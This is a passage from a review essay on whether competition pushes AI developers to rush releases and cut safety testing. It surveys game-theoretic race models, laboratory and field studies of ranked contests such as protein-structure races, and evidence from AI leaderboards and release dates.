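| Three labs, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the loss from waiting. A lab that delays alone loses the same month but affects only its own third of the hazard, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points. It also falls behind in the race for the prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points. A racing lab therefore won't wait another month unless doing so lowers the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times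 the threshold under a common rule.

Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with a common rule. The contest and labs' failure to fully account for the danger they create both contribute to this gap, and the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If labs first account fully for the danger they create, the contest explains only 39%. Neither share is more correct, because the two causes strengthen each other. The two shares average 65%, but this falls to 44% when Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

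These percentages depend on assumptions about how fast labs race, not on measurements of real competition. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. At that speed, one more month would lower the hazard by 8.3 points. Impatience and the shared danger account for 0.75 points, and Gan sets the strength of competition to account for the rest. If labs hurry for some other reason, for instance because they think the danger is smaller, the figure for competition includes that effect too.

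The assumed danger matters as much as the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, the labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even if they were not competing. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous.

Restraint by one lab achieves little in this model. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. More safety work also has a limited effect. When Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If developers behave this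 way, faster development would offset part of the benefit of rules that require more testing.

Open publication works much better, at least in an ideal form. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger and bring forward the arrival date for everyone. Gan shows that labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish after a delay and keep some research private, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

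### Hidden progress

The labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing at g. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

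What happens depends on the rate of disaster during a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger even when both firms race, and they cannot sustain a slower pace.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, but a strategy of always racing is not, because a firm in the lead would do better to slow down.

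With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the disaster rate is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its initial profit, and racing forever is worth 0.34, so both firms would prefer to pace. But a firm that slows down while an equally matched rival keeps racing gives up the lead without reducing the danger, which is determined by the faster firm.

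Firms can escape this trap if each threatens to race as soon as the other does, but the threat is weaker when progress is hidden. Suppose a rival learns of a firm's progress only when the firm deploys its model, after a fixed lag. In the example, secretly racing yields 0.34 if the rival responds at once and almost 0.42 if the lag is very long. Pacing yields 0.40, so secretly racing is more profitable once the lag exceeds about 0.6 units of time. At that lag, the cheating firm gains a lead that raises its profit by 36%, and it keeps that lead after the rival finds out.

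This complicates safety testing, because a long period of internal use, like the six weeks for Mythos Preview, helps a developer find problems but also hides its progress from rivals. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators track their internal progress. Rivals would then learn early when a firm's progress sped up, and developers would not have to shorten their tests.

### Where the models disagree

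Race models differ on how information about rivals affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to choose a lower level. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, so the same knowledge lets them detect and punish a rival that speeds up. AI developers release models every few weeks and can respond to one another, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a developer in the last days before a launch has only one decision left to make, and news of a close rival may well make it hurry.

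Most of the models predict that more competitors make the race worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed. In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 28 months with two labs, 18 with three and 15 with four. An earlier model by Polborn (2025) predicts the opposite, with the danger appearing as soon as there are two competitors and additional ones making everybody less reckless.

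Whether adding firms brings the first release forward can depend on how the model divides the market. When Qi adds a third firm, the first mover keeps 60% of the market and the other two get 20% each. This makes following half as attractive and moves the first release from 0.72 years to 0.28. If the first mover instead always got one and a half times as much as each later firm, the date would stay at 0.72 years however many firms joined. The models therefore provide good support for the claim that two rivals will hurry more than a monopolist, but much less for the claim that a sixth developer makes the other five hurry more.

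The models also differ on whether one firm's caution slows its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to a safer pace, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school. Gan finds that a small step back by one lab can slow its rivals or speed them up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds no benefit from starting safely and then copying the other side, although such strategies often sustain cooperation in other games.

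Qi and Gan model open publication differently. In Gan's model, all labs publish everything at once, which removes the contest. In Qi's, only the slower firm gives its system away, so the leader releases earlier to make money before a free alternative arrives. Actual open releases are closer to Qi's case because the leading developers keep their best models closed.

The models differ most on whether great danger alone would stop a race. In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster ruins only the team that took the risk. If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large, safe behaviour wins out once the chance of disaster exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but unsafe behaviour still spreads.

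When a disaster hits every firm, staying out of the race offers no protection. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, that a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and that a rival will build AGI anyway, with a 40% chance of catastrophe. Building AGI then has an expected value of 60 − 80 = −20. But a firm that stays out expects −80, because it suffers the catastrophe anyway. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 30 − 80 = −50. Joining is the better choice unless it raises the chance of catastrophe from 40% to above 52%.

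*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which focuses on the United States and China, likewise argues that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage leads players to bypass safeguards even when catastrophe is possible. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because, in their model, the leading firm can reduce the risk by slowing down. A firm cannot do this when a rival is level with it and keeps racing. Two firms that start level and see each other's progress only after a delay can stay stuck in a race even when the risk is high.

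Shared danger therefore restrains a firm only if the firm's own caution noticeably reduces the danger and the firm itself would suffer in a disaster. An ordinary model release rarely meets the second condition. Launching a week early might help criminals commit fraud or break into computers, but most of the victims would be other people, and the developer would still be in business. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when they have so little to fear from a disaster.

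## Experiments and field studies of ranked contests

Race models and tournament theory assume that competitors work out their best move and make it. Experimenters can check this by paying volunteers to compete under a model's rules, and field researchers can look for the same behaviour in jobs where rank matters. The competitors studied so far have been students, online volunteers, biologists, fund managers and weightlifters, so applying the results to AI companies requires some argument.

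### Effort and risk in the laboratory

*Tournaments and Piece Rates* (Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, 1987) reports the first laboratory test of tournament theory. Students competed in pairs for 25 rounds. In each round, both chose a number that stood for effort, and higher numbers cost them more. The experimenters added a random number to each choice, and the student with the higher total won the larger of two fixed prizes. Other students worked for a piece rate, which paid them only for their own output.

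In evenly matched contests, average effort was close to the level that theory predicts. But individual choices varied far more than they did under the piece rate, probably because choosing well in a contest requires guessing what the rival will do. A theory that accurately predicts the average across many pairs of students can therefore still be wrong about any one of the few companies at the AI frontier. Players with a built-in disadvantage also tried harder than predicted, so a developer that has fallen behind may reduce its effort less than the theory suggests.

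In a 2010 experiment by Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka, two players each chose between a safe strategy and a risky one, and one player could start with a lead. The best choice depends on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed and fail together. In the earlier example, the follower is 20 points behind and wins about 31% of the time by gambling on an untried training method, assuming no other luck is involved. If both developers try the method and their results are independent, the follower's chance of winning rises to 36%, so the leader should play safe. But if the method works equally well or badly for everyone, a leader that copies the follower is certain to keep its lead. In this example, copying is better whenever the correlation between the two results is above one half.

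Nieken and Sliwka's participants mostly behaved as the theory predicts. AI developers use similar chips and methods, so their results may well be correlated, and a leader that hears about a rival's gamble has a reason to take the same one.

In 2014, Kristoffer Eriksen and Ola Kvaløy reported another experiment on risk-taking in tournaments. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) review six studies of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They conclude that people often take greater risks when doing so improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the reward. They add that the effect depends on the contest's rules and on the player's standing, gender and earlier wins or losses.

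### An AI race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han's own experiment, published in July 2026, comes closest to the subject of AI safety. They recruited people online and asked each to play a company in a technological race against one rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a small amount in an experimental currency, in which 100 units were worth £2:

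| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 unit | 0.6 units |
| Unsafe | 2.4 units | 2 units |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied shared it.

Choosing Unsafe also increased the risk of a setback at the end of the race, which would wipe out everything the winner had earned in it. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90% for different groups.

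The paper's formulas give the average earnings of players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 60% and 90%, both players do best if both are careful, but each should choose Unsafe if the other always does. At 10%, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones.

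A player can also win with very little risk. If the rival always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice in a nine-round race gives the player a half-step lead and the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. After the first round, players chose it 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected players' attitudes to risk to affect their play, and measured those attitudes beforehand by having each player choose one of six gambles, from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how players acted in the race.

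Players with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

### The rival's last move and the player's position

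After both predictions were refuted, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest model, the coefficient is about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8. Someone with an even chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 65% chance after seeing the rival choose it.

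A separate analysis that let each pair have its own general tendency to choose Unsafe gave a coefficient of only 0.28, just short of statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from habits a pair formed early rather than from responses to the rival's latest move. The rival's move was also not random, since it could be a reply to the player's earlier moves. For these reasons, Fernández Domingos and Han describe their results as associations rather than effects of one round on the next.

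The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant when the model included each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

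The effect of position is hard to study here because choosing Unsafe moves players forward faster. Those who like taking risks end up in front, which can hide any tendency of followers to become reckless. The rules also gave followers a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to fear. Unsafe paid 1.4 units more per round whatever the rival did, and a player who was sure to lose could collect this with no risk of a setback.

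The biggest limitation of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is that it never varied the competition. Everyone faced one rival and the same prize, so the experiment cannot show that ranking makes people choose unsafe development. A suitable comparison group would play the same rounds with the same risks but receive 50 units each, whoever finished ahead. Some would probably still choose Unsafe, because it paid more in every round. The difference in unsafe choices between the two groups would measure the effect of the contest.

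### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with seven language models as players. The repetition was not fully independent, since Fernández Domingos and Han are among its co-authors. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

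Models with similar averages could respond to different things. The rival's previous move best predicted the next choice for Claude Sonnet 5, as it did for people, while the gap between the players best predicted it for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to game theory than human behaviour was. In the main version of the theoretical model, Unsafe choices fall from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%, whereas people's choices did not change over that range.

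Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led, which fits the idea that followers take more risks. When the instructions described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues think the order reversed because Unsafe choices put a player in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. People who won their races had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than people who lost.

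Instructions had a much larger effect than position. Changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models that played the game may have understood it better, but the paper reports no such test for them. Their choices are therefore poor evidence about how managers at an AI company would behave.

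### The race to publish protein structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides the best field evidence that competition leads to rushed work. It studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows a crystal of the protein, records how it scatters X-rays, and fits a model of the molecule to the data. The team then deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective measures of how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them. Taking more time usually improves the work, but it also gives a rival the chance to publish first and take most of the credit. The teams are competing to be first, as in a preemption game, rather than for a place in a ranking.

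Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. They based the predictions on facts known before the work started, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. Two or more teams raced to solve about 10% of proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance, compared with 6% of those at the 10th. Scientists finished the more important proteins two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The same scientists did worse work on important proteins than on their other projects, so the result does not simply come from careless scientists choosing popular topics.

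Important proteins might also be harder to work on. Adjusting for molecule size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size captures only part of the difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore studied publicly funded consortia whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups cared less about being first and wrote papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If important proteins are harder to work on, they should be harder for the consortia too.

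The consortia took slightly longer on important proteins, while other scientists worked faster on them. Quality fell with importance in both groups, but more steeply among the other scientists. Hill and Stein's preferred estimate, based on the difference between the two groups' slopes, is that competition speeds up work on important proteins by more than four months and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations. That drop would move a median structure to about the 34th percentile. Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative because the consortia may also have felt some competition. It could be too high, though, if difficulty rises faster with importance among the proteins that other scientists chose. The consortia mostly worked on smaller and simpler proteins.

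They next compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more rivals because of their medical uses, and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race. They were also slightly simpler on average, so difficulty should not explain worse results. But teams might also hurry with human proteins because a drug company or patients were waiting for the result, in which case the comparison would not isolate the effect of competition.

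Hill and Stein's estimates all point the same way:

| Comparison | Change in time | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and less important proteins | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the consortia's pattern | More than 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | About 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
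| Survey: rival likely or unlikely | 6 months less planned | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

In a more direct test, structures that did turn out to be in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which the races that actually happened measure poorly. This is plausible, since a team may rush against a rival who never appears. But it leaves the indirect comparisons as the evidence that competition lowers quality.

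The survey in the last row of the table avoids some of these problems, because Hill and Stein assigned the level of competition at random. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some were told that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and others that this was unlikely. Those told to expect a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, a reduction of about a third. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their computer code, was only 3.4% lower, though people may be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check. Only about one in ten of the scientists contacted gave a full response, and their careers were not at stake because the project was imaginary.

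Hill and Stein asked more than 8,000 scientists across ten fields the same questions. Competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced planned checks in most. An AI developer that shortens its time to launch by a third may likewise cut its tests by much less than that.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) finds that the winners of these races get more attention, but that teams beaten to a result are only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists apparently rush even when the loser keeps much of the credit. If AI developers respond in the same way, somewhat reducing the advantage of first place might not slow them much.

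Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, judging by the best structure eventually deposited for each protein. But improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again, which costs about $120,000 each time. At that price, Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving rushed work. In the meantime, some structures were too imprecise for designing drugs. About 35% of structures from outside the consortia missed a commonly used resolution threshold.

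### Fund managers and weightlifters

Published rankings also influence investors, who tend to put money into the mutual funds with the best returns for the year. Managers usually earn fees on the total they manage, so a manager whose fund is behind in June has a reason to take more risk. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks tested this in 1996 with monthly returns from 334 American growth funds between 1976 and 1991. They compared how much each fund's returns varied in the earlier and later parts of the year. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their risk more than funds that were ahead.

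Jeffrey Busse challenged the result in 2001. Six monthly returns give only a rough measure of risk, so he used daily returns, and the difference between losers and winners disappeared. He traced the earlier finding to correlations between returns on successive days, which distort risk estimates based on monthly returns. Evidence from hundreds of funds had appeared to support the theory, but it depended on how researchers measured risk. This problem is harder for studies of AI developers, which have far fewer companies to compare and no daily record of safety testing.

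Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found in 2009 that the response also depends on what managers stand to lose. When managers feared for their jobs, those who were behind reduced their risk relative to the leaders, because the threat of dismissal outweighed the chance of a higher rank. This fits the prediction that trailing AI developers will test carefully if they have much to lose from a public failure.

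Weightlifting offers a clearer measure of risk because lifters must announce a weight before each attempt, and heavier weights are more likely to end in failure. Researchers can see how much risk an athlete chose as well as whether the lift succeeded. In a 2012 study of professional competitions, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found that lifters just behind the leaders took more risk than either the leaders or those far down the table. Lifters also performed worse than expected when they were close to the top.

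If AI developers behave like weightlifters, companies just below first place should take the most risk. Those far behind may have too little chance of winning for a gamble to be worthwhile. But a lifter who chooses too heavy a weight mostly harms their own result, so the study is of little use for judging risks that fall on the public.

### What carries over to AI developers

The protein study is the closest parallel to AI development because the scientists also decide for themselves when their work is ready and usually cannot see their rivals' progress. It is therefore reasonable to expect that some AI developers hurry when they fear a rival will launch first. The size of the effect cannot be applied to AI, because nobody can convert 0.4 standard deviations of structure quality into days of safety testing.

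Some differences between the two settings make rushing more likely in AI, and others make it less likely. The archive publishes the quality of every structure, so colleagues can see evidence of a team's careless work. Outsiders know much less about how well a developer tested its model, which makes it easier to skimp on testing. On the other hand, a large company has lawyers, business customers and a safety framework that may stop it from launching early, while a small research team can often decide alone. A serious failure could also harm an AI company far more than a low-quality structure harms a biologist.

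None of these studies isolates the effect of a public AI leaderboard. Fund managers and weightlifters respond to published rankings, but their rank is tied directly to fees or medals, while the value of a place on Arena is less certain. The laboratory contests offer cash prizes. The biologists compete for credit that lasts for years, whereas an AI model may lose first place within weeks.

Hill and Stein's method may be more useful for AI than their numbers. Non-profit and university developers could serve as the comparison group, as the consortia did, since they depend less on market share. If commercial developers shortened their tests as a launch season grew more crowded and the comparison group did not, competition would be a more likely cause than a general change in testing methods. The main obstacle is measurement, because AI developers choose which tests to report in a system card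 and how much detail to give, whereas every protein structure is scored on the same scales.

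## What release dates and ranking records show

Outsiders can see when each AI model came out and how it ranked, so they can partly check whether companies respond to their rivals.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index and counts the days from the release of each new leader to the release of the model that beats it. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead on 29 February 2024. It was the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026, and their median time on top was about seven weeks.

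But a model often loses first place to its own maker's next model. The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table give this sequence since August 2025:

| Leader | Developer | Took the lead | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
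| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | Still leading in June |

In four of these six changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI led from 11 December until at least June, about six months. Developers therefore lose their place to rivals less often than the seven-week figure suggests.

Some of these leads are also too small to trust. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when it is well within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the index, by 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Epoch AI's later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0, although neither company had released anything that would change the order.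 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on its own index from 9 June, but the model's lead shrank from four points to one by mid-July.

New models launch more often than the ranking leader changes. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) lists 20 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026, excluding small and specialised versions. Together the four companies launched one about every 15 days. Anthropic averaged 48 days between its own launches, OpenAI 52, Google 61 and xAI 74.

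*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measures how long developers take to beat their own best score on a benchmark. The median time for each developer ranges from about 2.6 to 4.8 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the fastest. Developers therefore release models more often than they beat their own best score on any one benchmark.

### Catching up on Arena

Companies might respond to rivals by working hardest on whatever their rivals do better. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, by Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen, looks for this pattern in Arena's records of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Arena publishes separate scores for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and the study uses eight of these categories. Each time a developer's top model changed, Raman, Fang and Chen compared the new model's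 gain in each category with the old model's gap to the best rival. They included the twelve developers that had enough of these changes, which made 106 changes in total.

For every 10 points further a developer trailed in an area, its next model typically improved by 4.8 points more in that area. For example, if a developer trailed by 30 points in coding and 10 in mathematics, its next model would typically gain about 10 points more in coding than in mathematics. Larger gaps went with larger improvements for 10 of the 12 developers.

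The gap between a company's model and its rival's can be large because the rival is strong or because the company's own model is weak, and an appendix to the study separates the two. Among companies whose old models had the same score, those facing a rival that scored 10 points higher had new models that scored 0.8 points lower, with a margin of error from about 3 points lower to 1.5 points higher. Developers improved where they had been weak, but there is no sign that a stronger rival made them improve more.

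Some of this could happen without any leaderboard. If poor training data made one model bad at mathematics, the company's next model would probably do better anyway. Raman and colleagues tested a related possibility, that bad luck in the voting makes both the gap and the next gain look larger. They split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and compared the scores from each. Luck produced only about 1 point of apparent improvement for every 10 points of gap. The test does not cover real variation in quality between a company's models.

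Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused developers to catch up, because competition and model development change together. A new training method can raise every company's scores in the same months, and each company's progress changes the gaps the others face. There is also no comparison group of similar, unranked developers.

The top of the board has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. Some of this narrowing may reflect a longer list, since adding models tends to bring the tenth-best closer to the best. Still, tournament theory predicts the strongest pressure when rivals are nearly level, and more companies are now in that position.

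### What first place is worth to customers and investors

Raman and colleagues examined whether customers follow the rankings by matching Arena scores with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure usage.

This figure is weak evidence about the value of being first. A model 150 points behind the leader would lose about 70% of their direct contests, while only 26 points separated first from tenth in IT之家's table. The 70% share therefore covers the whole top ten and many models below it. Customers may avoid clearly weaker models without caring which of the leading ones ranks first. Usage also became more spread out, with a measure of how many developers share the market rising 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026.

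*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI usage. Software developers probably make up a larger share of its customers than of the public, and 70% of its customers use models from at least two providers. Customers who can switch easily should respond to a new top-ranked model faster than a company tied to one supplier, so OpenRouter data may exaggerate the commercial value of a high rank.

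Investors react to major releases. Borri and colleagues found that in the five days around a launch by a leading developer, shares of the companies most exposed to growth in AI use rose 1.7 percentage points more than those of the least exposed. Adjusting for general market patterns reduced the difference to 0.9 points, which was only weakly significant. They did not test whether the reaction depends on the new model's rank, so the launch of a second-ranked model might move shares just as much.

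### Whether launches cluster around rivals' launches

Observers often notice that AI companies release models close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites four leading developers that released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026. Such timing is evidence of rivalry only if close releases happen more often than they would by chance.

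Suppose a company launches a model on some date, and its rivals make n launches a year on random dates. A rival's launch falls within a day of the company's if it comes on the same day, the day before or the day after. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 3/365)^n.

For a window of a week on either side, 15 replaces 3.

| Rival launches a year | Chance of one within a day | Chance of one within a week |
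|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12% | 47% |
| 30 | 22% | 72% |
| 60 | 39% | 92% |

A total of 60 rival launches a year is realistic if small models are counted. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over eight years, or about 47 a year. At 60 a year, almost every launch would come within a week of another by chance.

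Companies also avoid weekends. All 20 launches on Thomas and colleagues' list were on weekdays. If every company launches only on weekdays, the 39% rises to about 45%, even if each chooses its date independently.

The same list of 20 launches allows a rough comparison with random dates. Two launches, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, came within a day of a rival's, compared with about three expected by chance. Ten came within a week, compared with about 11 expected.

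Waiting times also help show whether launches are bunched. Bunching lengthens the average wait for the next launch, because someone who starts waiting on a random day is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one. Thomas and colleagues report an average wait of 14.5 days over this period, close to the roughly 14.7 days expected from random launches and longer than the 7.7 days expected from evenly spaced ones.

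The late-2025 burst is not very surprising either. If each of the four companies had launched the same number of models on random dates, there would have been roughly a one-in-three chance that all four would launch within some 25-day stretch of those ten months. People notice such a stretch after it happens and forget the quiet ones, such as the seven weeks without a launch that began on 17 December.

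The result depends on which models and dates are counted. Thomas and colleagues leave out coding models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, which removes the February coincidence. They also date Grok 4.3 to 30 April, while Epoch AI lists a beta version on 17 April, a day after Claude Opus 4.7. Adding GPT-5.3-Codex and using Epoch AI's dates gives three pairs of rival launches within a day of each other instead of one. If launch dates were random weekdays, three or more such pairs would occur about a third of the time.

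Twenty launches are also too few to rule out an effect from rivalry. Even if rivalry doubled the expected number of close pairs, the chance of seeing one or none would be about one in five. No published study appears to have tested whether a larger list of AI launches is more clustered than chance would produce. The claim that companies launch in response to one another therefore remains unproven.

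Even convincing evidence that releases cluster would need careful interpretation, because companies that follow the same calendar also tend to launch at similar times. The longest gap on Thomas and colleagues' list falls over the winter holidays. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese releases before and around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. It argues that companies choose the season because they expect rivals to launch then and because people are online, which would be a reason to launch even without rivals.

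A single company can also produce bursts of releases. *Real Option AI* (2025) models a developer that alternates between quiet periods, small updates and major new versions, without treating the pattern as a response to competitors. Rivalry can also spread launches out, as in preemption models or when a company avoids a date on which a competitor will get the press coverage. If some companies launch close to their rivals' dates while others avoid them, the two effects could cancel out and make the dates look random.

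### Whether early release pays

*Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) examines the rewards for speed among much smaller developers on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It applies Hill and Stein's ideas about scientific races to 66,935 models that people made by adapting 805 existing ones. The study compares how many "likes" each adapted model received with how soon it followed the original and how many similar adaptations came out that week.

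Models received about 3% fewer likes for each month of delay, and about 5% fewer when twice as many adaptations were released in the same week. Both figures adjust for downloads. Likes fell with delay in 11 of the 12 monthly groups, and with the number of same-week releases in 10.

Part of the penalty for delay may come from how Liu and colleagues counted likes. They collected all the totals on 3 February 2026, so an adaptation released on 1 July 2024 had 19 months to attract likes, while one released a year later had seven. Adjusting for downloads helps somewhat, because older models also had longer to collect those. But if early release brings more downloads, the adjustment also removes part of the reward the researchers were trying to measure.

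The findings fit the idea that being first brings recognition, but they leave open whether developers cut work short to get it. Unlike Hill and Stein's research on protein structures, the study does not show that racing lowers quality. Likes measure popularity, and Liu and colleagues had no data on technical performance or safety. Early models could have been worse and still received more likes because they attracted more attention.

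### Other reasons for a launch date

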